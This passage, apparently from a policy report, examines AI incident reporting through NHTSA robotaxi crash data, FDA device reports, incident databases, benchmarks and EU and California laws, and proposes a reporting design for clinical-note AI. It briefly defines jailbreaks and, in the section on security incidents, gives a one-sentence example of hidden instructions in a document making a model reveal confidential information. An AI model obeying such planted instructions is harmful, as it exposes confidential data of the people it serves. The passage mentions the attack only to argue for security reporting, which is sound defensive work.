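The weakness may lie in what hospitals do with the reports. In a 2017 paper in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 investigations of serious events at one American institution over eight years. Investigators most often proposed training, process changes and reminders about existing policy, and similar events kept happening. Training and reminders are quick and cheap, but they rely on tired people remembering them. A connector that doesn't fit the wrong tube prevents a misconnection even when a nurse is distracted, but one hospital usually can't make a manufacturer redesign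 it. Hospitals therefore have a version of the Route 4 problem, in which the people who hold the reports can't change what causes the harm.

Hospitals have had clearer results when they chose one harm, measured its rate and introduced specific changes together. In Michigan, more than 100 intensive care units adopted a short list of steps to prevent infections from catheters in large veins, and tracked their infection rates. Pronovost and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006 that the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within 18 months.

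The Michigan study had no control group, so some of the improvement it reported may have had other causes. English intensive care units later adopted a similar approach in stages, and infections in adult units fell by about 60%. But units that had not yet started the programme were improving too, and Bion and colleagues concluded in 2013 that much of the fall was probably part of a wider trend. Without the staged introduction, researchers could easily have credited the programme with the whole improvement. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team introduced its measures without such a comparison, so it is also uncertain how much of the 83% reduction they caused.

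## AI incident data, hazard lists and benchmarks in particular sectors

Driving has the most complete data on harm involving AI, because American companies must report crashes in which an automated system was operating. Reports about medical AI are mixed in with reports about every other kind of medical device. Databases that cover all sectors rely mostly on press articles. Few AI hazard lists or benchmarks cover a single sector in detail.

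### Crashes involving automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. In May 2026, 106 companies had to report, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

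A crash may have to be reported if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report a crash if someone was killed or sent to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For automated driving systems, it also has five days to report a crash in which a vehicle needed towing, and it must report less serious crashes monthly.

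NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, reduced the monthly crash reports that companies must file. If another driver scratches a waiting robotaxi and the repair costs $600, the company no longer has to report it, though it must still report a scratch that its robotaxi leaves on a parked car. The amendment also removed many duplicate reports. Because of these changes, counts of minor crashes from before and after June 2025 are not comparable. NHTSA expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,300.

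NHTSA publishes the crash data every month, and a mid-2026 release covered the period up to 15 May. Companies can ask it to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Without the software version, an outsider can't tell whether an update fixed a problem.

The most important omission from NHTSA's crash data is mileage. The agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns users that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far these travel. Waymo's vehicles were in 797 reported crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Without mileage, that number can't show whether Waymo is safer than a rival with 50 crashes.

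NHTSA received fourteen comments on the order in spring 2026, and some asked it to collect data on mileage or near misses. The agency declined to add either. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and said it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for finding defects, since a few reports of robotaxis failing to stop for school buses would justify an investigation. But it means the agency's own dataset can't show whether automated driving is becoming safer.

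The Level 2 data can also miss crashes, because most of these cars belong to private owners and a manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains. A company whose cars send crash data automatically will therefore appear to have more crashes than one whose cars don't.

The order's future is not fully settled. Like other federal data collections, it needs periodic approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and people don't have to respond to a collection without a valid approval number. The last three-year approval dated from March 2023, and NHTSA was seeking a new one in May 2026. The agency also plans to turn the order into a regulation. Another planned rule, listed by OMB, would identify metrics for tracking the safety of automated driving. However, Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*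 (2026) reported that NHTSA has withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme on safety and transparency.

### What Waymo's own crash rate can show

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and a comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

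Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it sends to NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same areas. It weights the human rate toward the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This means dividing the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the reduction.

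Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's data, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures. An error in the mileage is unlikely to explain Waymo's lower injury-crash rate. Its cars were in about 182 injury crashes, and human drivers would have that many in about 48 million miles. Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold for its cars to be no safer than human drivers on this measure.

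A partly independent study also found a large reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were off public roads, weren't really crashes or happened under manual control. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. 22% met that test. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

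Teoh and colleagues still had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and they couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because none published enough data. They also think reading every crash description will be unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, use the same injury scale as police databases, and require companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation.

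The choice of human benchmark can change the result. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 35% reduction in crashes overall. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and they also use different benchmarks. Waymo's gives more weight to the city's busiest streets, while the one Teoh and colleagues used for IIHS covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, where driving may be less risky on average.

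Even an accurate rate leaves out some kinds of harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but the company's comparison covers only surface-street crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so this one would apparently not count.

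Counting only vehicles that were involved in contact makes the comparison fairer, since police records also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. But it misses some of the harm a badly placed robotaxi can cause without contact. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. Waymo's worst mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place.

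The exclusion of freeways became more important in November 2026, when Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California to intervene (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The 82% figure is not evidence about safety on freeways. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents, so they wouldn't appear in NHTSA's crash data either.

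Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with how well the cars drive. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Comparing Waymo with that average can test whether it improves on today's traffic, but not whether it drives as well as a sober person in a new car. Deaths are still too rare for a precise comparison, because at the human rate in the IIHS study, 271 million miles would produce only about six fatal crashes.

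Waymo updates its comparison about every three months. The previous update, which Waymo (2026) described in June, covered more than 220 million miles through March. The company also keeps a log of changes in method, with links to older versions of the data (Waymo, 2025). This is good practice for any steward, but Waymo decides what the dashboard measures. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that such dashboards can work as publicity that plays down unusual failures and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Waymo's results also can't be used to judge its competitors, and a company with a poor record has an incentive not to publish it.

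### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA publishes and periodically updates a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. By July 2025 the list had more than 1,200 devices, most of them for analysing medical images. It gives each device's name, maker, specialty and date of authorisation. It does not include failures, and the FDA says it is not a complete list.

Researchers have to match the listed devices with reports in MAUDE, the device database that the FDA is merging into its new reporting system, to find failures. The reporting form has had no dedicated field for whether AI contributed to an event. Handley and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2024, read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and judged that the AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Even if all 108 judgments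 were correct, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 60%, depending on the 148 unclear reports.

Such reports can show what went wrong when they have enough detail. In an earlier study, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2023, Lyell and colleagues examined 266 events involving 25 kinds of machine-learning device. About 16% of the events involved actual harm. The main contributor in 82% was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Mistakes in using the device made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm. A manufacturer that tested only the algorithm would miss both kinds of problem.

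Babic and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) linked 823 devices authorised up to 2023 to 943 reports and found that a handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports. The other devices may still be unsafe, because some failures go unnoticed. If software fails to mark a tumour on a scan and the radiologist misses it too, nobody has a reason to file a report. Hospitals also don't publish how often they use each device, so researchers can't calculate the number of reports per use.

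### Incident databases that cover all sectors

Three main databases collect AI incidents from every sector. The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as an attempt to give AI the shared memory of failures that aviation has, according to its founder's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) followed in 2019, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023.

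| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | An independent non-profit of the same name | OECD |
| What it includes | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Incidents and public controversies, including those about simpler algorithms | Harm, and events that could plausibly lead to harm |
| Who selects entries | Editors, from public submissions | Editors and volunteers | Software that scans the news |
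| Size | 1,200 incidents from 5,300 reports in October 2025 | Roughly 2,000 entries in 2025 | Many thousands of events |
| Updates | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous and automatic |

AIAAIC, the OECD and the AI Incident Database count different things, so their totals can't be compared. If a newspaper reports that residents oppose a city's plan to use facial recognition, AIAAIC could list this as a controversy and the OECD could list it as a hazard. The AI Incident Database would count it as an incident only if someone alleged that harm had occurred or nearly occurred.

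The databases also record different information. The AI Incident Database names the developer, the organisation using the system and the people harmed, and groups all the articles about one event. AIAAIC also records the system's purpose and the issues it raises, such as a lack of transparency. The OECD classifies incidents by industry, kind of harm and severity. Anyone merging the three has to match events by hand and decide which of their categories correspond.

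The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to reduce this problem. Only seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, so a steward can adopt the essential fields without collecting the rest. McGregor says the framework built partly on his database's work and led to standards projects at ISO and the European standards body ETSI. But a common form can't add facts that the original article left out, such as the model's version or how many people used it.

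### Why press-based counts are not rates

A count of AI incidents based on press reports, like a count of reported aircraft incidents or drug side effects, reflects changes in use and reporting as well as changes in risk. Suppose a chatbot's use doubles, the risk per use halves, and journalists become three times as likely to report each case. The count triples (2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3), although each use is safer and the total amount of harm hasn't changed.

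*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely press-based counts follow mandatory reports. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Over 85 months, the AI Incident Database recorded zero to four incidents a month involving automated vehicles, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

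Abraham and colleagues then tried a method from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete counts of a disease. They sorted each month into one of six phases:

- no known incidents
- rare incidents
- rapid expansion without effective controls
- persistent and uncontrolled
- persistent but controlled
- rare and controlled

Applying the same rules to the press-based and official series produced matching phases in 15.3% of months. Chance would give 9.7%, so Cohen's kappa was just 0.062. The press-based data had no incidents in more than half the months, whereas companies reported collisions to California every month.

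The paper also calculates incidents per mile driven. It describes this rate as declining, but the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so these data don't establish that automated vehicles became safer.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase and use the counts as one input. To show how, they used the press reports to identify three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor, Cruise, in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They acknowledge that these were changes in how many cars were on the road, not in the danger per mile. They already knew the industry's history, so the exercise is weak evidence that experts could do the same for an unfamiliar technology.

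Their second case, deepfakes, has no official count for comparison. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of "stars" that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A star shows only that someone bookmarked a tool, and that person may never have used it for fraud. The adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Under the six-phase rules, this period counted as persistent but controlled, but Abraham and colleagues labelled it "uncontrolled" because nobody had shown that any measure had broadly reduced the risk. Their label may be the better description, but they based it on judgement rather than the data.

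Conclusions drawn from incident counts can spread quickly. In 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline saying that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale and attributing the claim to a "study". A steward that publishes such a conclusion should state next to it what the count can't show.

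### Hazard lists and benchmarks

Researchers have ranked AI risks by sector, but a ranking is much less detailed than a hazard analysis. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) reports an expert survey in which respondents judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors for most of 24 risks. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* lets users explore the results, which cover 14 sectors. A bank could use these results to argue for more safety staff. To decide what those staff should do, it would still need to work out how, for example, a lending model could wrongly reject applicants and which checks would catch the error.

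The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, planned a practical guide for software developers that would identify the main safety concerns in finance, health care, education and law, based on how experts in each field wanted to use AI. The Alliance called it a "living" guide that would change over time. In January 2026, the version history in *Ranking AI Safety Priorities by Domain* (2024) still had only one entry, V0.0.1, dated 25 September 2024. In May 2026, the project page, also titled *Ranking AI Safety Priorities by Domain*, still had a promise to publish the group's findings and no mention of a newer version.

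The guide had therefore gone at least 15 months, and probably longer, without a new version. It relies on a working group and volunteers, and the Alliance set no date for the next edition. The European aviation register also depends on outside experts, but EASA has to reissue it every year and give each entry a status. A yearly deadline would have made the AI guide's delay obvious, though it wouldn't have guaranteed good content.

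MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, maintains a more developed benchmark called AILuminate. It tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice. The categories are grouped into physical, non-physical and contextual hazards. Version 1.0 appeared in December 2024 with about 24,000 English prompts. MLCommons published half of them for practice and kept the rest hidden, because a developer that knew all the prompts could train a chatbot to pass the test without making it safer in general. In 2025, MLCommons added French prompts and a draft test of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules.

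AILuminate's grades depend partly on a baseline. MLCommons compares each chatbot's share of unacceptable responses with that of a reference system built from openly available models. A chatbot is "good" if its share is between half and one and a half times the reference, and "fair" if between one and a half and three times. If a chatbot and the reference both fail on 2% of prompts, the chatbot is "good". If MLCommons switched to a newer reference that fails on 1%, the same chatbot would be only "fair". As with hospital infection ratios, users need to know which baseline a grade refers to.

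The benchmark is also too general for most decisions within a sector. It puts medical, legal and financial advice into one category, so a hospital can't use the grade to learn how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Because AILuminate measures responses to test prompts, a good grade doesn't show how much harm the chatbot causes in use. Finding that out would require comparing grades with incident rates, which don't yet exist for chatbots.

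### Laws that require incident reports

The European Union and California have both made some AI incident reports compulsory:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The national authority where the incident happened |
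| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

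The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The duty for high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these systems, in most cases to December 2027. Companies will have little to report before those rules apply.

The EU AI Act adds little incident reporting for vehicles and medical devices, the two sectors that already have the most data. It mostly leaves vehicles to their own legislation. For medical devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. Its main effect will probably be in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, where no regulator has collected reports of harm from AI before. National authorities must report serious incidents to the Commission,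 but the Act doesn't require a public database of them.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its incident reporting rules cover a few kinds of extreme event, such as someone being hurt because a developer lost control of a model. A chatbot giving one patient dangerous advice would normally not be covered. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. Because the law applies to few companies and the events are rare, the first summaries may contain almost no incidents.

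No US federal law requires companies in every sector to report AI incidents. According to McGregor, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define terms such as vulnerability, failure and safety incident, and begin with voluntary measures that could lead to federal reporting. He expects the definitions and thresholds to be politically difficult. He says the infrastructure to collect, analyse and share AI incident reports on a large scale doesn't exist yet, even where the law requires companies to submit them.

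## Which of these arrangements carry over to AI

People who want AI companies to share incident data often point to aviation. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says flying became safe because the industry committed itself to learning from every failure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting that AI policy could draw on. The argument from analogy has four premises:

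- Many operators each see few severe failures, so they learn more from pooled records than from their own.
- People who report failures need protection.
- Past failures help predict future ones, because systems change slowly.
- Someone has the power to act on the findings.

Each of these is only partly true of AI.

### Rare failures and shared models

AI systems make mistakes far more often than airliners crash. Lab Manager quotes George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania as saying machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% performance, whereas safety engineers want error rates of about one in a billion. If an AI tool drafts 200,000 clinical notes a year for a hospital and 3% contain a significant error, the hospital has 6,000 faulty notes a year and doesn't need anyone else's data to learn that the tool makes mistakes.

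Pooling still helps hospitals discover rare kinds of error. If the tool confuses two similar drug names once in 200,000 notes and staff notice a tenth of these mistakes, a hospital that produces 200,000 notes a year will discover one every ten years on average. A pool of 100 such hospitals would discover ten a year.

AI also differs from aviation in that one base model, a general-purpose model that other companies build products on, may serve hospitals, banks and cars at once. Suppose an update makes the model occasionally drop the word "not" when it summarises a long document. A hospital's tool then loses the word from "do not give penicillin", and a bank's loses it from "not liable for this debt". If the health and banking regulators each receive four reports, both may blame careless users. An analyst who saw all eight reports, with the model's version on each, would be more likely to suspect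 the model.

A clean record is also less reassuring when many organizations share the same model. A hundred hospitals using the same version don't test it independently, and one update can give them all the same fault on the same day.

However, many AI incidents have little in common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam and help in planning attacks with explosives. McGregor's examples include a system that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate. An engineer trying to fix the number-plate reader would learn nothing from the scam, so a general database is useful to her only if she can search it by model and task.

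### Who reports, and who gets sued

A pilot who reports to ASRS can usually avoid a penalty, and a European controller has a legal duty to report. Most people who use AI have neither reason to report, and the person harmed may not have used the system. At a 2024 workshop covered in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society gave the example of a New York City chatbot that misinformed businesses about the law. The workers and tenants whose rights were at risk would have had to know which law a business was breaking before they could complain.

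Professionals who use AI are better placed to report errors, but they may miss a larger share of them as the AI improves. David Bates of Harvard University told the workshop he was concerned that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 40 errors per 1,000 notes and doctors catch 80% of them, which leaves eight in patients' records. A better version makes 20 errors, but doctors catch half, which leaves ten. The tool looks much safer because the errors that doctors could report fall from 32 to ten, even though more errors reach patients' records.

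Companies can see much more than their users can. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, while public databases have only what someone has published or volunteered. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would join his database in a network of contributors, but after eight years it has not formed.

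He blames liability for the companies' absence. Someone suing over a product has to prove harm, and a company's own account of how its AI hurt people could become evidence. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies do keep complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

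Companies rarely respond to incidents in the AI Incident Database, which fits this explanation. Its editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. But companies may also ignore the database because they gain nothing by replying. Unlike OREDA's data, the database is free to everyone, whether or not they contribute.

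McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make each company's products safer, but other companies would still repeat the same mistakes unless someone shared the requirements.

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should change its law to separate AI incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigation authorities, as aviation has done (summarised in Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). Ansari adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

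Under the current EU AI Act, the duty to report serious incidents is meant both to detect risks early and to ensure accountability, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents*. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the authority that receives a report seven days to take appropriate measures. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The company may also face civil claims from the people affected.

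The Commission's reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But that statement alone wouldn't stop a claimant from using the facts in the report. European aviation law goes further by barring authorities from using occurrence reports to assign blame.

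*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) treats the aviation law as proof that a duty to report is compatible with non-punitive treatment, and suggests something similar for AI. This is right about individuals, but the AI Act puts the duty on the company, and a company that knowingly releases a faulty model is not like an air traffic controller who makes a slip. Immunity would weaken the company's reason to fix the model. Lawmakers could instead protect the employee who reports and the analysis that follows, while leaving the company liable for the harm, much as American law already does for hospitals.

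### Models that change within months

An airliner can stay in service for decades, so a hazard that investigators find one year usually still matters the next. Aviation rules also allow AI only in tasks unrelated to safety and ban machine learning during flight, according to *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025). Aviation's safety record is therefore weak evidence that its reporting systems could cope with machine learning.

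AI developers often replace a model within months. The documentation that Ansari captured in May 2026 covered three versions of one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Version 4.6 still had a manual limit on how much the model reasons, but Anthropic was phasing it out and had removed it from 4.7 and 4.8. A company whose product relied on that limit couldn't assume its old test results still applied after moving to 4.7.

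If an investigation takes six months and the model changes every four, the investigators may report on a version that nobody uses any more. Some findings, such as that tired doctors sign drafts without reading them, will remain true however often the model is updated. A finding that one version confuses two drug names is out of date once that version is replaced, although someone should test the next one for the same fault. The people who maintain a hazard register could mark the entries that depend on the model and reopen only those when it changes.

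Rapid replacement makes pooling more valuable, although it is usually an argument against relying on past incidents. Suppose each version lasts four months and one hospital produces about 67,000 notes with it. If the hospital would notice a certain error whenever it occurred and saw none, it could rule out only rates above about 45 per million. A hundred such hospitals using the same version and seeing no errors of that kind could together rule out rates above about 0.45 per million. No single hospital could produce that many notes before the version was replaced.

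A system can also become unsafe while the model stays the same. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the 2024 workshop that Cruise had taken its self-driving cars to San Francisco without training them enough on articulated buses. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies committee calls for continuous assessment after deployment because a model's performance can degrade when its surroundings change. In most sectors, manufacturers must already retest and recertify safety-critical systems after a change. The committee expects that these rules will need to be expanded to cover continual model updates.

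### Who can act on a finding

Before the Potomac collision, the FAA had both the data and the power to move the helicopter route. With AI, several organisations usually share the power to fix a hazard. If a hospital's drafting tool omits allergies, the hospital can warn its staff or stop using the tool, but it can't retrain the model. The company that sells the tool can change its instructions to the model or switch to another one. Only the model's developer can correct the fault for every customer, but the developer may never learn of it. If it does, a software correction can reach customers within days, whereas airlines had about five years to install better terrain warning equipment after the FAA ordered it.

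Many governments do not require anyone to report AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no reporting requirement of their own, although two of the ten, France and Germany, are subject to EU law. Only three provisions in the study set both a deadline and a penalty for missing it, and two of those came from the EU.

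AI also has no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, and accept the criticism that press articles rarely contain enough technical detail to help a developer avoid the same mistake. They cite one exception, a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. He could do this largely because transport investigators had published detailed reports.

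Richards and colleagues therefore propose using the database to learn how people and institutions respond to harm. Many incidents in which a large technology company both developed and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to create the most demand for new laws. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that the press coverage behind these patterns is not a representative sample. Lawmakers could still use such findings to see where nobody is taking responsibility, but an engineer would need an investigation to learn what to fix.

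The National Academies committee wants an independent, publicly funded body for each area of application. Companies would have to report crashes and near misses caused by a system misreading its surroundings. The body would analyse the causes, and the rules would require companies to upgrade systems already in use. The committee also wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it enters broad use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents.

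Proving safety in advance is especially attractive when models change quickly, but it requires knowing what to test. Nobody would have tested how a self-driving car handles articulated buses without realising that they might cause it problems. The committee therefore proposes that experts keep revising the test scenarios to include recent failures. Randomising the scenarios would make it harder for a company to design a system that passes the test but fails elsewhere.

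### Sector systems and a general one

The strongest practical reason to build a separate system for each sector is that sectors have the denominators needed to calculate rates of harm. Ansari's evidence shows that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count the text that goes into and out of their models for each request. These counts don't show whether a request produced a clinical note or a recipe, or whether anyone came to harm. A hospital's records system can count the notes and link them to patients. If a customer runs a model on its own computers, the developer may have no count.

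Each sector also has its own experts and regulators with legal powers. A doctor can tell whether leaving out a family history was dangerous, and a medical regulator can order a recall. An office that handled every kind of AI would have to hire such experts for each sector or ask the existing regulators to do the work.

But sector systems can miss faults in a shared model, and some uses of AI have no obvious regulator. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) leaves open how organisations should share responsibility for monitoring when the signs of an incident are scattered. It also describes a debate about whether companies should have to report near misses. Such reports would reveal more problems, including harms that look trivial individually, but staff would struggle to review them all by hand.

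McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents. Governments already know how to collect security data, through systems such as the CVE list, and companies object less because the data don't point to a defective product. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a document that make a model reveal confidential information. The same attack could work on a hospital's model and a bank's, so a general system is the right place to report it. McGregor wants governments to label these records clearly as security data and to expand the system later. Starting with security is sensible, but if governments never expand the system, it will leave out ordinary mistakes such as wrong doses.

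A better arrangement would keep full reports in each sector and send a short technical record to a general body. The record would list the base model, its version, the task and a category of error. If hospitals and banks reported the same fault in the same version, the general body could warn the developer and every affected sector. The general body would need the version from every company, so it couldn't work with data like NHTSA's, where companies may ask the agency to withhold the version.

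To protect privacy, *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends standard categories instead of free text, with enough reports in each that nobody can identify an individual case. That would suit the general body. The sectors should also keep the free-text narratives, because analysts can't choose a category for a hazard nobody has thought of yet.

The EU has part of such a link. Under the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, national authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. But injuries from medical devices fall under device law and don't reach the Commission by this route, so the link is missing in a sector that already collects reports of harm. The National Academies committee considers it essential to align general AI standards with each sector's standards, and incident reporting needs the same alignment.

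A general body would also be harder to fund. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that a few companies bear the cost of preparing for failures while the benefits spread across society, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. He is writing about crises involving the most powerful models, but the argument applies here too. He adds that without steady funding, monitoring can become occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

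Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance for specified emergencies. Good plans could help a company win government contracts. Companies could also file plans for a serious fault in a shared model, covering who would tell hospitals and how quickly the previous version could be restored. He lists the American agencies that lead on protecting critical infrastructure as one existing model for coordination. Each agency brings together the owners and operators in its sector.

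### An illustrative design for AI that drafts clinical notes

The following hypothetical design covers 100 hospitals, each with a tool that listens to consultations and drafts 200,000 notes a year. A clinician checks and signs each note.

| Element | Design |
|---|---|
| Hazard register | One public list, with an owner, controls and status for each hazard, and a mark if it depends on the model |
| Report route | A button beside the draft, with serious harm also going to the regulator |
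| Denominator | Signed notes, by model version, specialty and language |
| Review triggers | A change of model, instructions, specialty, language or records software; three similar serious errors; a warning from another sector |
| Steward | A patient safety organisation that neither sells nor regulates the tools |
| Funding | A fee of 5 cents per note from the companies that sell the tools |

The register would start with hazards such as a missing allergy, a record of an examination that never took place, a wrong dose and a note in the wrong patient's record. Each hazard's owner must be able to act on it. The seller might own the missing allergy, while the hospital would own the risk that clinicians sign notes without reading them, because it controls their workload.

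When a clinician presses the button, the software attaches the draft, her correction and the model version to a report. The hospital removes the patient's details and sends the report to the steward. In the United States, the analysis would probably be legally privileged, but the original draft and signed note might not be.

Clinicians won't report every error, and Bates told the 2024 workshop that medicine's reliance on spontaneous reports has reduced harm less than people wanted. Each hospital would also compare 100 randomly chosen notes a month with recordings of the consultations, with patients' consent, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes a note. With 10,000 notes checked each month across the group, an error in 3% of notes would appear about 300 times, enough to reveal a substantial change. An error in one note out of 200,000 would appear about once in 20 months, so the steward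 would still depend on reports for rare faults.

Dividing the number of reports by the number of notes shows which reports deserve attention. Suppose an old version has 30 reports of wrong doses in 6 million notes, and its replacement has 15 in 1.5 million. The new version has half as many reports but twice the rate. If the true rates were equal, the new version would get 15 or more of the 45 reports by chance only about one time in 40. Clinicians may be reporting more because they are watching the new version closely, so the steward should investigate before concluding that it is worse.

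The seller would have to name the base model in its contract and give 30 days' notice of any change. The steward would run the new version on a set of recorded consultations, some of them secret and regularly replaced, and reassess the hazards that depend on the model. An urgent security fix could go ahead immediately and be reviewed afterwards. A yearly review would catch gradual changes that hadn't triggered a reassessment.

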